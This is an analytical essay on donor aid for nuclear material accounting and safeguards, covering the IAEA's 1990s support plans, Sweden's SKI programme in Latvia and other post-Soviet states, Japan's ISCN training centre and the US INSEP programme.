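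The IAEA began in 1992 by sending its own staff. Thorstensen, then director of one of the IAEA's safeguards divisions, describes the work in *Nuclear material accounting and control*, an article from early 1995. Fact-finding teams asked each government when it was likely to join the NPT and whether it would accept technical visits to prepare for that. They also found out whom to contact and started a list of needs. On later technical visits to the main facilities, staff recorded how much material moved through each plant and how the operator measured it. At some sites they compared the measurements with international standards. By early 1995 the IAEA had made 13 visits to Ukraine, eight to Kazakhstan, and one each to Latvia and Lithuania.

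The IAEA discussed the lists with the governments concerned and sent them to possible donors. Some donors had already started bilateral programs, which the IAEA did not try to replace. It asked donors to add money and coordinate their projects.

Donors met in Vienna on 27 and 28 May 1993. Eleven countries sent representatives: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Hungary, Japan, South Africa, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, also took part. All said they were ready to help in a coordinated way, though this did not commit them to a particular sum. By early 1995, seven countries had put up funds and were at work or about to start, and others were willing to join if the IAEA needed them.

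The result was a Co-ordinated Technical Support Plan for each country. The plan listed the needs to be met, the period for each activity, and the areas each donor would cover, and the recipient government had to approve it. A committee with a responsible person from each donor and from the IAEA then oversaw the work, so recipients knew whom to contact if equipment did not arrive.

Each plan had two phases. The first dealt with urgent gaps in the law and the accounting system, especially those blocking a safeguards agreement. In the second, donors would help complete the legal framework, improve operators' measurements and strengthen physical protection and export controls. This order was sensible because an authority with no legal power to demand figures cannot send the IAEA a reliable first report, while a plant can improve its scales after inspections begin. Donors attached training to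 each technical activity so that someone would be able to use the equipment when it arrived.

The lists also made it easier to choose donors by what they knew. Hungary ran Soviet-designed reactors of the same type as Ukraine's, and in November 1993 Hungary and Sweden organized a course at Hungary's Paks nuclear plant on accounting for these reactors' fuel. That same month, the British government held a course on uranium processing and breeder reactors, both of which Kazakhstan had.

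By early 1995 Belarus, Latvia, Lithuania, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed on plans, each with donors and enough money to carry it out in full. No comparable figure exists for Resolution 1540, under which an offer of aid often depended on finding the money. Thorstensen wrote the article while donors were still visiting the facilities they had agreed to help, so it is good evidence that the IAEA got donors to divide the work but little evidence that they finished it.

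The IAEA kept the arrangement going into the late 1990s, when donors and recipients still met in Vienna every year to report what they had done. All five countries have safeguards agreements in force today, but these can't be attributed to the plans alone. Joining the NPT obliged the countries to have such agreements, and donors also had bilateral programs in some of the same places. The IAEA does not seem to have published a final account of which tasks donors completed. An evaluation of Swedish aid found that donors had duplicated some of the work.

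### Who should be in charge

Advocates of a strong central coordinator point to the trouble recipients have finding donors. The Stimson Center collected more than 1,400 entries for its database of aid programs and projects, which involved over 90 funding or implementing partners, but it found no single forum where a state could meet them. It urged the US president to create a yearly forum within the Global Partnership, a group of 31 countries that fund nonproliferation work, and to pay for a State Department office that would help states write proposals. According to the center's project page, *Assistance Support Initiative*, a 2021 paper found that formal requests went unmatched despite hundreds of aid activities on offer.

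A coordinator can also spot needs that no donor is meeting. If each donor plans alone, two of them may train the same three officials while neither replaces a plant's faulty scale. If the donors share a list of requests, they can see that nobody has taken on the scale and raise it at the next meeting.

Bilateral aid also has advantages beyond the credit it brings donors. A donor that runs its own program controls its own money and can answer for the results at home. It can start when the two governments agree, without waiting for the fifteen members of the Security Council. A recipient may be willing to show one trusted partner the weak points of a nuclear plant but reluctant to describe them on a form that the UN will put on its website. Officials who work together for years also learn things about each other's offices that templates don't capture.

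The case for bilateral aid is weakest for countries that don't interest any donor. A coordinator is hardest to justify when it depends on political agreement. Giving the 1540 Committee more authority would probably increase that dependence, because its members, who took three years to revise a procedure, would also have to agree on who gets the money.

The evidence favors combining central coordination with bilateral aid, much as the IAEA did in the 1990s. A technical body visits the country, writes one list with the government, and gets a donor to take responsibility for each part. The donors keep control of their own money and do the work bilaterally. COMPASS similarly pairs states with partners. The 1540 Committee's poor record is weak evidence against this kind of coordination, because the Committee never had the money, the detailed lists or the authority to assign tasks.

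Some of the difference in results surely comes from the circumstances rather than the design, so the comparison is not a fair test. Donors in 1993 feared loose nuclear material in the former Soviet Union and might have paid under almost any arrangement. The IAEA also had a direct interest, because it would soon have to inspect these plants. Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in every country, and many of the requests come from places where the danger is less obvious.

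Even in the 1990s, countries with smaller nuclear programs waited longer for help. Estonia and Kyrgyzstan had received fact-finding missions by the end of 1993 but still had no agreed plan in early 1995, and the IAEA had not yet visited Tajikistan. One donor had offered to help the remaining states set up the basics. A good list helps donors divide the work they already want to do, but it gives them no reason to take on the rest. The dedicated fund that the Committee proposed in 2016 still looks like the most direct way to get that work done, provided that a technical organization decides how to spend the money.

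## Setting up the law, the authority and the accounting software

Sweden was one of the donors that took on tasks under the IAEA's plans for the former Soviet republics. It had to help build accounting systems in countries that had left such matters to Moscow and where nearly every law and manual was in Russian. SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, ran the program from late 1991.

Two detailed accounts of the work survive. Ek, Wredberg and Andersson (2000), who all worked for SKI or advised it, describe the work project by project up to June 2000 in *Swedish Support Programme on Nuclear Non-Proliferation in Central and Eastern Europe*. Jonter (2004) evaluated it from outside in *Swedish Nuclear Non-Proliferation Assistance Programme in Russia and Latvia*, written for Sida, the Swedish aid agency, which had paid for most of the work since 1999.

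By June 2000 SKI had begun 109 projects and finished 77. Jonter puts total spending for 1992-2003 at SEK 95.4 million, about €11 million at the mid-2000 exchange rate. That is half of what the EU later budgeted for its CBRN centres in a single year, but a much larger share of the Swedish money went to accounting. In 2000 SKI listed current and recently finished projects totalling roughly SEK 21 million. Nearly half of that came under "nuclear material control," though the heading also covered management courses and a new part for a telephone exchange.

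### The order of work

SKI usually started in a new country with seminars for officials, members of parliament and plant managers, and took some of them to see Swedish nuclear plants. The work then had a logical order, starting with a law, then an authority to enforce it, then accounting software, and then better instruments.

SKI set up the International Group of Legal Experts in 1994, with a Swedish chair and members from Australia, Norway and Finland. The group wrote model laws, commented on governments' drafts and helped prepare new ones. It recommended a short framework law, with the details left to regulations. It also recommended requiring a license for every nuclear activity and setting penalties for breaking the rules. Licensing helps accounting because a plant that needs a license to hold uranium can lose that license if it doesn't keep a ledger.

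Setting up the authority was politically harder. Ek and colleagues describe the independent regulator as one of the most important changes for legislators, who were used to decisions being made at the top. In Kyiv, after each working meeting with the regulator, the legal experts met the parliamentary committee responsible for nuclear policy, because the committee could block whatever the regulator had agreed to.

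SKI's consultants based the accounting software on the Swedish system and adapted it to each plant. The software produced the ledger, the physical inventory list and the inventory change reports that safeguards agreements require.

Instruments came last. At the Ulba fuel plant in Kazakhstan, SKI installed the software first. It later worked with the EU's Joint Research Centre to study what the plant needed to measure uranium solutions, calibrate its scales and use seals. Better scales would have been useful at any time, but the plant also needed a system that could use their readings.

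SKI applied a "package principle" to each project. The package included system design, hardware and software, training, and at least three years of maintenance and support once the system was running. A plant takes stock only about once a year, so three years of support let its staff do this about three times while help was still available. Donors can easily leave this support out, because they can report success as soon as the computers arrive.

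### Software often came before the law

The project list in Ek and colleagues shows that SKI often departed from this order.

| Country | Swedish help with the basic law | Accounting software at the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Draft law in May 1994 | Specification in 1995; no installation listed |
| Kazakhstan | Draft law in November 1994 | September 1994 |
| Ukraine | Advice from April 1995 | October 1994 |
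| Lithuania | Draft law in October 1995 | By December 1995 |
| Latvia | Advice from June 1995; law passed in October 2000 | November 1999 |

In Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the software was installed before SKI had offered a draft law or sent its legal experts. In Latvia, it arrived almost a year before parliament passed the law. SKI probably had little choice, because these countries would soon have to report to the IAEA, while a nuclear law had to pass through several ministries and then parliament. Most of the plants belonged to the state and were used to sending figures to a ministry, so the software could work for a while without a modern law.

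SKI was stricter about the authority's mandate, as its work in Russia shows. Russia approached Sweden in 1992, and SKI chose to work with Gosatomnadzor, the civilian regulator. But Minatom, the ministry that ran most of the nuclear program, owned most of the material and had more power within the government. The two bodies competed, and their responsibilities were not clearly divided. SKI suspended the work in 1993, when little was under way besides an accounting project at a fuel plant.

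The aid resumed in 1995, when SKI judged that the regulator had clearer goals and could prioritize its needs. The two governments signed an agreement in 1997. Jonter concedes that the early spending in Russia produced poor results, but argues that the contacts from those years made the later projects possible.

The suspension was reasonable for this kind of aid. An accounting system needs one body to receive the plants' figures and query them. If SKI had trained the regulator's staff for a task that Minatom then claimed, the training would have been wasted. If SKI had helped Minatom instead, it would have strengthened the organization the regulator was supposed to check. The delay had a downside, because many governments feared thefts of Russian material in those years. Fences and locks, which the United States paid for at many Russian sites, depend less on who the regulator is.

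These cases suggest that a country can install accounting software before its law is finished, as long as everyone agrees which office is in charge. The law still has to follow, because an informal mandate lasts only while the plants cooperate. This conclusion comes from a few countries, and nobody tested the alternative of waiting for the law.

### What the evaluation found in Latvia

Latvia was a small case, with no nuclear power plant. A Soviet-built research reactor at Salaspils, near Riga, ran from 1961 to 1998, and in 1991 the country held more than six kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. It also had a store for radioactive waste, and radiation sources in hospitals and factories. After independence, officials took over the Soviet controls as best they could and improvised when new problems came up.

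Jonter, an associate professor of economic history at Stockholm University, evaluated the program part-time between January and May 2004, with seven and a half weeks allotted for the work. The evaluation drew on archives, visits to offices and facilities in Latvia and Russia, and interviews with 34 people. Twelve of them worked for SKI or advised it, and seven were Latvian officials or contractors.

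Jonter called the program "highly successful" and concluded that Latvia had reached an internationally accepted standard of material control. All the experts Jonter consulted agreed, including officials at the IAEA. The IAEA's opinion carries the most weight, since its staff receive the reports and check them. But Jonter gave no count of late or incorrect reports, which would have been better evidence than an official's impression. Jonter also had no time for a proper study of costs, and did not compare Latvia with a country that had managed without Swedish help.

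It gives two totals for Swedish spending in Latvia, SEK 5.98 million in the summary and SEK 7.60 million in a table, because of a single misprint. The table gives spending for 1992-1998 as "1 80200", which produces the lower total if read as 180,200 and the higher one if read as 1,802,000. The higher total is almost certainly right, because Ek and colleagues list five Latvian projects finished before 1999 that together cost SEK 767,000.

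Latvia therefore received about 8% of the program's money. The accounting software was a small part of that. Sweden paid SEK 392,000 for it, or about €47,000, and Norway added 250,000 kroner. Sweden later spent four times as much on a project to improve border control.

### The only official who knew the software

The authority had so little material to track that it needed only one person to run the software. A Swedish consulting firm trained an official to use it. According to Jonter, the system worked well and met the IAEA's recommendations until the official suddenly died.

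Nobody else at the authority had learned the system, and the accounting ran into difficulties. The colleague who took over did not know that the Swedish program offered technical support, and tried unsuccessfully to learn the software from its manuals instead of calling the firm. Jonter does not say when this happened, how long the trouble lasted, or whether Latvia's reports to the IAEA were late.

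The package principle was meant for this situation. Sweden had promised support after installation, and the successor only had to ask for it. But nobody else at the authority seems to have known about the offer when the official who had dealt with the Swedes died. A donor can prevent this cheaply by giving the contact details to the head of the office as well as to the person it trains, and by having the supplier call every month or two, which would have let the firm learn of the death within weeks.

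Jonter's main remedy was better documentation, including manuals in the national language, a library of essential material, and better ways of passing information between the organizations involved. Latvia's waste store already had Latvian manuals for some of its computers and cameras. Manuals in the local language are worth paying for, but the successor in this case had manuals and still could not learn the system from them.

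A trained deputy would have been a better safeguard. Sending a second official to the same course costs little. But in a small authority the deputy will have another job and may soon forget the software unless they use it regularly, perhaps by preparing every third or fourth report.

Sudden deaths are rare, but officials often leave for other jobs. Jonter described high staff turnover as an international problem and thought Sweden could do little about it beyond improving documentation. Pay was one likely cause in Latvia, where an engineer with nuclear training could earn much more at a private company. An official who resigns can at least explain the job to a successor before leaving, if the authority finds one in time.

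The donor's side had much less turnover. Most of SKI's consultants stayed with the program throughout its first decade, and people in the recipient countries often took them for SKI staff. This continuity made the aid run more smoothly, but it also meant that some of the people who best understood a country's accounting system lived in Sweden. SKI's goal was for each country to run its system without outside help.

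### How much the EU had to do with it

Latvia applied to join the EU in 1995 and became a member in 2004. To qualify, it had to bring its nuclear law into line with EU rules and satisfy Euratom, the European nuclear community, which has its own safeguards system. SKI's program there emphasized laws suited to EU membership, and SKI designed the software to meet the requirements of both Euratom and the IAEA.

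Jonter considered the wish to join the EU an obvious driving force behind Latvia's progress. It gave ministers a reason to pass a technical law and pay for a regulator, whether or not Sweden offered to help. Norway, Germany, the United States and the IAEA also worked in the country. Swedish advice may well have improved the law and brought the software sooner, but the evaluation can't show how much of the result Latvia would have achieved without it.

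Membership also changed who deals with the accounts. Latvia had its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA from December 1993, according to the IAEA's list of agreements. On 1 October 2008 the EU's joint agreement took effect for Latvia, and the IAEA suspended the national one. Latvia now deals with the IAEA through Euratom, which has a chance to catch mistakes made by the authority in Riga. Kazakhstan, for example, does not have this advantage.

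### What remains in Latvia

The law and the authority have both lasted. The framework is still the *Law On Radiation Safety and Nuclear Safety*, which Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, passed in 2000 and has amended several times, including in May 2024. The authority, the Radiation Safety Centre, dates its founding to 9 July 2001 on its website.

It lost its separate status in July 2009, when it became part of the State Environmental Service, a larger agency that answers to a ministry. IAEA reviewers found in 2019 that it was still effectively independent despite the merger, with its own budget line for salaries and 16 of its 17 posts filled. By August 2025 its two divisions had a total of 14 staff, according to the Radiation Safety Centre's *Republic of Latvia National Report* (2025).

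The accounting is harder to judge, partly because there has been less material to account for since the spent fuel from Salaspils went back to Russia in May 2008. It is unclear whether the authority still uses the Swedish software, though after more than 25 years it has probably replaced it.

The 2019 reviewers also found that the authority had not documented some of its processes, including nuclear material accounting. Jonter had recommended better documentation 15 years earlier, and the country's accounts had already suffered because only one person knew how to keep them. Someone was presumably still doing the work, but a successor might again have had trouble finding out how. The authority has since documented the process. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to the Republic of Latvia* (2024) found it in the management manual, which the authority had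 updated that May.

The follow-up team also praised a training system that comes close to what Jonter had in mind. The authority records lectures by staff and guests, sorts them by topic, and makes them available to every employee. The archive had more than 170 training events by late 2024. Anyone who attends an international event must also tell colleagues what they learned. The review covered radiation safety in general, so it doesn't show how well the archive would prepare someone to take over the nuclear accounts.

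Some of the continuity may come from people staying, which preserves knowledge well, but only until they retire. Dace Satrovska, the director at the time of the review, was apparently already writing for the centre in 2003, when it published a history of Latvia's nuclear work credited to that name and three others.

The authority may soon have more to do. In May 2025 the government told the energy ministry to begin the first phase of preparing a nuclear power program, possibly together with Estonia, though it has not decided to build a plant. That October an international team examining Latvia's emergency response noted a shortage of qualified specialists, according to BB.LV's *Latvia Not Prepared for Nuclear Catastrophe* (2025). Safeguards would have to draw on much the same pool, since the regulator has 14 people in its two divisions.

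### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

Latvia had little nuclear material and a strong reason to reform. The Swedish program had harder cases in countries without an early prospect of EU membership. Ek and colleagues are the main source on those countries, and their account ends in mid-2000. They had an interest in the program's success, but they still report several problems.

Ukraine had by far the largest task, with 14 working reactors at five power plants. SKI supplied accounting software for four of the plants, which had 11 of the reactors, and Finland helped the fifth. In 1997, about three years after the first installations, SKI reviewed how the plants and the authority were using what it had given them. Staff at both the plants and the authority were unsure of the scope of IAEA inspections and of each side's rights and duties under the safeguards agreement. They also knew too little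 about measurement equipment, and some of their instructions were incomplete.

The software may have been producing its reports, since a clerk can fill in a form correctly without knowing how the inspector will use it. But confusion over inspectors' rights can turn a routine visit into a dispute. SKI discussed the findings with senior officials in March 1998, and the Ukrainian regulator decided that its inspectors stationed at the plants should also handle safeguards, which meant more people needed training. SKI deserves credit for looking, but the first two courses, for plant staff and inspectors together, did not take place until February 2000, about two years after the seminar.

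Kazakhstan's problem was aging software. SKI had installed its programs at the authority and all four nuclear facilities by the end of 1994. Five years later, only the Ulba fuel plant had received an upgrade. The others still ran on the older DOS operating system, and SKI could not make them safe in time for the date change on 1 January 2000. It planned temporary fixes at three sites for SEK 240,000, and its June 2000 report says the equipment for them was still being bought. This fits poorly with the report's statement elsewhere that the Swedish systems either had the latest version or were getting it.

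The three-year support period helps explain what happened. For software installed in 1994, support would have ended around 1997. By then the IAEA was starting to require more information than the old programs could supply. In Ukraine, new versions for the authority and four power plants cost Sweden almost SEK 3 million, more than a poor ministry could pay out of its office budget. Three years of maintenance is enough to teach people how to use a system, but it covers less than one generation of software, and the package principle left open who would pay for the next.

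Belarus made the least progress with its accounts. SKI sent the government a draft nuclear law in May 1994, followed by a specification for an accounting system and proposals for record-keeping in 1995. By 2000 SKI was giving legal help there a low priority because of unstable political conditions, and SKI's list of authorities running Swedish accounting software did not include Belarus.

Work on physical security at a single site went better. In December 1996 Sweden and Japan finished a protection system for the nuclear fuel store at Sosny, a research center near Minsk. When the three-year maintenance period ended, the donors and the center agreed to extend it for at least another year.

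## Training the officials who keep the accounts

Sweden mostly trained officials to run the software it had just installed, while Japan built a permanent training center for many countries. At the Washington nuclear security summit in April 2010, the Japanese government promised a center to help Asian and other countries strengthen nuclear security. It opened the center, called ISCN, that December within the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a research body with experience in every step of the nuclear fuel cycle. Naoi, Robertson and Noro (2016), who worked there, describe its first years in *The Capacity-Building Support Activities of the Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

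The center's courses fall into three fields, according to JAEA's web page *Instructor Training Program*. Nuclear security courses teach people to protect material and plants from theft and sabotage. The second field is safeguards and state accounting systems. The third is the international nonproliferation framework, covered in seminars where the center explains the treaties to officials and finds out what support their country needs.

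Japan was teaching nuclear material accounting long before ISCN existed, and ISCN took over the main course in 2011. Between 1996 and 2014, 317 people from 51 countries completed the course, according to JAEA's *核不拡散・核セキュリティ分野の人材育成に関わる5年間の総括と今後について* (2015), a review of ISCN's first five years.

In April 2025 JAEA merged ISCN with its human resources center, which had taught reactor engineering, emergency response and environmental monitoring. The new organization, still abbreviated ISCN, inherited a program that has trained instructors from Asian countries since 1996, though in subjects other than accounting.

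### How many people learned accounting

By August 2016 the center had given 105 courses to 2,901 participants, according to *Good practices in provision of nuclear safeguards and security training courses* (2017). By November 2025 it had given 264 courses to 6,940 participants from 117 countries and six international organizations, as Inoue (2025) reported in *JAEA/ISCN Activity Report*. These totals combine all three fields and include Japanese officials and power company staff. At least in the government's figures, a person who takes two courses counts twice.

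MEXT, Japan's education and science ministry, funds the center and evaluates it every five years. The table combines MEXT's *核不拡散・核セキュリティ関連業務の中間評価結果（案）* (2020) with its successor, *研究開発課題の中間評価結果（案）* (2026). The years are Japanese fiscal years, which begin in April.

| Field | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | Foreign participants, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | 1,879 people, 78 courses | 1,355 people, 58 courses | 603 |
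| Safeguards and accounting | 496 people, 24 courses | 375 people, 17 courses | 340 |
| International framework | 34 people, 1 course | None | None |
| Total | 2,409 people, 103 courses | 1,730 people, 75 courses | 943 |

Over the ten years, about one participant in five took a course on safeguards and accounting. In the second period, more than half of the participants in security courses were Japanese, compared with only 35 of the 375 in accounting courses. The other 340, or 68 a year, were foreign. ISCN trains IAEA inspectors under the same heading, so probably fewer than 340 foreign officials learned to keep accounts.

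The 2010 pledge was about security, so this balance does not mean it failed. But the headline total is about five times the number of people trained in accounting.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. Naoi and colleagues counted 100 courses and 2,748 participants by March 2016. Adding MEXT's figures for the next nine years gives 257 courses and 6,356 participants by March 2025. The latest course total is seven higher, but those seven courses would each have needed more than 80 participants to account for the difference in participants, and ISCN's courses have usually had 20 to 25. The center and the ministry probably count some events differently.

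### What participants do

ISCN first gave its three-day introductory accounting course in January 2016, to staff of Vietnam Electricity, which was planning a nuclear plant in Ninh Thuan province. ISCN's *Training on Nuclear Material Accounting and Control (NMAC)* lists the sessions. After an introduction, the company presented its plans for the plant. The next part covered international law on security and safeguards, and then the state authority spoke about Vietnam's own rules.

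Most of the sessions dealt with accounting. Participants learned how to design and run an accounting system, what principles it follows, and which records and reports a plant keeps. They then practiced taking a physical inventory. Later sessions covered control of the material and how accounting fits with physical security.

ISCN holds its main course in Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, for officials from several countries. The course lasts two weeks and combines lectures, group exercises and visits to facilities. Some of the lecturers do nuclear material accounting at JAEA's own plants. Participants also visit Hiroshima or Nagasaki to see the harm done by nuclear weapons, which the accounts are meant to help prevent.

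Officials also have to learn how to receive inspectors. ISCN made a training video about inspections under the additional protocol, which lets inspectors enter a site with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes only two hours'. The IAEA put the video on its website for member states and used it in its own training, according to MEXT, and Japan's regulator adopted it too. This is a better sign of quality than praise from participants, because the IAEA could easily have used something else.

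A separate measurement course, offered since fiscal 2022, teaches non-destructive assay, which means measuring nuclear material without opening the container or taking a sample. JAEA's *人材育成支援事業の取組みと今後について* (2019), a plan for the center's training, explains that this takes two instruments for plutonium. A germanium detector measures gamma rays to find the mix of isotopes. A second instrument counts neutrons, and the two results together give the amount of plutonium. An official who has done this once can better judge whether a plant's figure is believable.

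South Korea has a similar center, and feedback from its trainees suggests what such courses should contain. *A Questionnaire-based Analysis of International Training Courses on Safeguards* (Shin, 2020) covers 139 questionnaires from nine courses with 163 trainees. Only 29% of the respondents had a working knowledge of safeguards, and none considered themselves expert. They found plant tours and exercises, such as filling in the IAEA's accounting reports, most useful.

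Shin recommended more basic material, more practice, and sessions on the small quantities protocol, which the courses had neglected. Only two of the 23 countries and territories that sent trainees had such a protocol, though about half of all states with safeguards agreements do. ISCN had reached a similar conclusion and planned a separate course in 2019 for states with the protocol.

### What Japan has measured

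From fiscal 2020 to 2024, between 97% and 100% of participants said the course they attended was worthwhile, against a target of 90%. The Korean courses averaged 92% on a broader question about satisfaction. Scores this high make it hard to tell a good course from an average one. Participants also answer the survey at the end of a trip, before they have tried to use what they learned.

ISCN gives short quizzes during its courses and uses the results to adjust later courses. MEXT's evaluation includes no scores. Giving the same test on the first and last days would take little effort and would show how much people had learned. Repeating it a year later would show how much they had forgotten.

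The best evidence comes from surveys and interviews that the center has conducted since fiscal 2015 with foreign participants, about five years after their course. MEXT reports that former trainees have taught colleagues with ISCN's materials and have written or revised guidelines, and that some came back to Japan as lecturers. These are changes in what people do at work, but the ministry doesn't say how many people replied, how many had done any of this, or whether they had studied accounting or security. People who have changed jobs are also the hardest to reach, so the replies probably come mostly from those who stayed.

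In *Providing Effective Human Capacity Programs for Asian Countries*, Naoi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2016) used such a survey and also pointed to wider progress in the region, such as Vietnam bringing its additional protocol into force in September 2012. Japan had held workshops there on the protocol, which may have helped. But ISCN was less than two years old then, and a government has many reasons to accept more inspections.

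Japanese government reviews track money and attendance better than results. The 2020 evaluation was supposed to show that the courses had built up countries' abilities. As evidence, MEXT cited a statement of thanks from Asian energy ministers and favorable comments from the NNSA, which helps run some of the courses. MEXT's *令和4年度第２次補正予算行政事業レビューシート* (2022), a spending review, recorded the target as fully met because JAEA had given its own work a grade of B or better.

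According to the same review, Japan spent 273 million yen on 17 courses in fiscal 2019, or about 16 million yen each. The courses had 414 participants, so the cost per person was roughly 660,000 yen, or $6,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The next year the pandemic cut the number of courses to ten, but spending hardly changed, so the cost per course rose to 28 million yen. Most of the money evidently goes toward keeping the center open, so an extra course would probably cost much less than the average.

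The 2026 evaluation rated the need for the training, its effectiveness and its efficiency as high, and recommended continuing. Its one suggestion about training was to draw more on the knowledge of plant operators.

Nobody appears to have published the share of former trainees who still work on nuclear accounts. ISCN could find this out by writing to each trainee's employer. There is also no public comparison of the reports a country sent to the IAEA before and after its officials took the course. Making one would need the IAEA's cooperation, because the reports are confidential.

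Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US research center, interviewed Americans who had returned from jobs at the IAEA. Most had stayed in the profession, but several were annoyed that their new jobs made little use of their safeguards expertise. A survey of former trainees should therefore ask whether they still keep accounts, as well as whether they still work for the same authority.

Donors know about the problem. Officials from the United States, the EU and Japan, among others, discussed how to measure training at a workshop in Tokai, the second in a series that began in 2017. According to ISTC's *Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security Training Metrics and Good Practices Exchange Workshop*, the participants planned to write guidelines. Some trainers already publish their evaluations. Sandia, a US national laboratory, published one of its physical protection course (Overholt 2015).

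### How quickly a trained staff disappears

The number of people who stay determines how often a country has to repeat the training. Take an invented country that trains 20 officials, and suppose that 20% of those remaining leave each year. After one year it has 16, after two years about 13, and after five years about 7:

20 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 6.6

To keep 20 trained officials when 20% leave each year, the country must train four new people a year. Over five years, that means training another 20. If it trains only two a year, the number of trained officials falls toward 10, because 20% of 10 is also two.

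The result depends heavily on the rate, as other invented figures show:

| Share who leave each year | Remaining from 20 after five years | Yearly intake needed to stay at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 1 |
| 10% | 12 | 2 |
| 20% | 7 | 4 |
| 30% | 3 | 6 |

Cutting the loss from 20% to 10% saves two training places a year for as long as the program runs. In some countries, a small rise in pay might therefore improve the accounts more than another course would. Donors rarely have a say in salaries, but they can ask about them before deciding how many people to train.

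Real intakes have been small. Indonesia sent 27 people to Japan's main accounting course between 1996 and 2014, or about 1.4 a year, which was more than any other country. If 20% of trained officials left each year, that intake would sustain about seven. Latvia sent four people in the same period, enough to sustain one. Both countries had other sources of training, so they probably had more trained officials than these figures suggest.

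Averages are less useful for an office with one or two people. If the only trained official has a 20% chance of leaving each year, the office has an 89% chance of losing its expert at least once in ten years. Suppose instead that the office has two trained officials, who leave independently, and that it fills any vacancy by the end of the year. The chance of losing both in the same year is 4%, and the chance of doing so at least once in ten years is about a third. Those odds are much better than Latvia's with one trained official, but the calculation is somewhat optimistic because a pay cut or a reorganization could drive out both people at once.

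In its 2019 plan, JAEA wrote that most of the needs it was trying to meet had changed little since ISCN opened. Turnover may be one reason, because a course that only replaces people who have left is useful but leaves the needs the same every year. The needs might also have persisted because there were too few courses or because governments did not use the people they had trained.

### Regional or national courses

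ISCN runs regional courses on subjects that many countries need, and sends instructors abroad when a problem is specific to one country. Naoi and colleagues explain that regional courses let the center help as many states as possible with limited resources. They also suit countries with too few safeguards officials to fill a class. But a country with only two officials loses half its safeguards staff when it sends one to Japan for two weeks, which is partly why ISCN tries to avoid clashes with other centers' schedules.

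A regional course can't easily train enough replacements for a country that loses four people a year. ISCN's accounting courses have averaged 21 participants, so if ten countries share the places, each gets about two. A country with several plants needs a national course, either from ISCN or as a series of workshops like those run by INSEP, the US program. Instructors can then use the country's own law and forms, and teach operators and officials together, as Sweden did in Ukraine.

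National courses take more preparation than regional ones because the instructors first have to learn the local system. It makes sense to send the future head of an accounting office to a regional course, where they can meet counterparts from other countries, and to train most of the other staff at home.

### The classroom or the plant

JAEA can teach in working nuclear facilities, which few training centers can do. JAEA says the IAEA told it that its course for inspectors on reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, was the only comprehensive one available. But radiation and secrecy restrict where visitors can go, and a plant can't stop work whenever a class wants to take an inventory.

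ISCN partly solved this with virtual reality. In fiscal 2021 it spent 11 million yen on a system for teaching safeguards at a simulated fuel plant, and 3 million yen on accounting exercises for an imaginary plant of the same kind. Together these cost less than one average course. Students can practice in the simulation without risk, but its scales show only the errors that programmers built in, so officials who will have to question operators about bad measurements should see some real equipment too.

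The practice should also match the official's job. For someone from a country with one small research reactor, checking numbered dummy items on a table against records with deliberate mistakes might be more useful than touring a reprocessing plant.

### Training people to teach

JAEA's *令和5年度成果と令和6年度取組のハイライト* (2024) gives the program's aim as enabling Asian countries to train their own people. The calculation above shows why this is attractive. A country that needs four new officials a year could train them at home indefinitely if it had a competent instructor.

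ISCN itself began this way, with training in physical protection. In August 2011 experts from Sandia taught a pilot course for JAEA engineers, researchers and managers. Two months later JAEA staff lectured in their first regional course, with Sandia's experts helping. By 2016 ISCN supplied most of the instructors and did most of the curriculum work, but a couple of people from Sandia still came each year, and new Japanese instructors still attended Sandia's own course. If a well-funded nuclear agency still wanted outside help after five years, a small regulator will probably need it for longer.

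Similarly, Indonesia's nuclear regulator and nuclear energy agency sent visiting researchers to ISCN to learn how to design and teach security courses. Naoi and colleagues describe a five-day course planned for September 2016 in Indonesia, with these researchers as lecturers. The example shows that the method can produce local teachers, but it too comes from physical protection. There is less evidence that the method works for accounting, where a country may have only a handful of students.

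The program that ISCN inherited in the merger does this more systematically. Future instructors spend three to five weeks in Tokai, then teach a course in their own country with a few Japanese experts present. The better instructors can return for about ten days of advanced study. JAEA could add nuclear accounting to this program without designing a new one, at least for countries with enough plants to need a regular course.

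Instructors also leave. If each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, a country that trained two has a 45% chance of having neither after five years. The country would have to keep training new instructors and store the teaching materials where they can find them. The authority also has to give instructors time to teach and pay for the course after the donor stops, which few recipients did in the EU's CBRN network. A donor could test this early by having the authority pay for the second local course while the foreign experts are still available to help.

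## Advising an authority over several years

An official may come home from a good course to find that the authority has no written procedure for the work, or that the regulations don't require plants to supply the figures. Another course wouldn't solve either problem. Someone has to work through the rules and procedures with the authority, and come back after it has tried to use them.

Two programs provide this kind of help. INSEP, the safeguards engagement program of the US agency NNSA, sends American specialists to partner countries and has kept up some partnerships for two decades. COMPASS, run by the IAEA, gives a small group of countries a package of help over about three years.

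### How INSEP works

According to NNSA's brochure *International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program*, the program (INSEP) aims to get states to adopt and follow IAEA safeguards agreements, build lasting capacity in their accounting systems, and test and introduce new safeguards technology. Most of its work with partners is on accounting for nuclear material and declaring it to the IAEA. The program has more than 40 partner countries and organizations, according to the brochure.

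Many of the advisers come from the US national laboratories, government research centers that employ specialists in measuring nuclear material, so they can help fix bad measurements as well as badly written rules. At the Ulba fuel plant in Kazakhstan, where Sweden had installed accounting software in 1994, INSEP staff worked with the plant's operators, the IAEA and the Kazakh regulator to measure holdup, the material stuck in pipes and other equipment, according to NNSA (2014). Accounting software can't find holdup because it contains only what the operator has entered.

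NNSA tailors each engagement to the country. Its lists of topics and methods suggest how an engagement might run in a country planning its first reactor. The country asks for help, perhaps because it isn't sure that its reports to the IAEA are complete. INSEP staff discuss its needs with the safeguards authority and the IAEA, taking into account the country's nuclear plans, any earlier cooperation, and what the authority can already do. They may hold early seminars for policymakers, because ministers control the authority's budget and any changes to the law.

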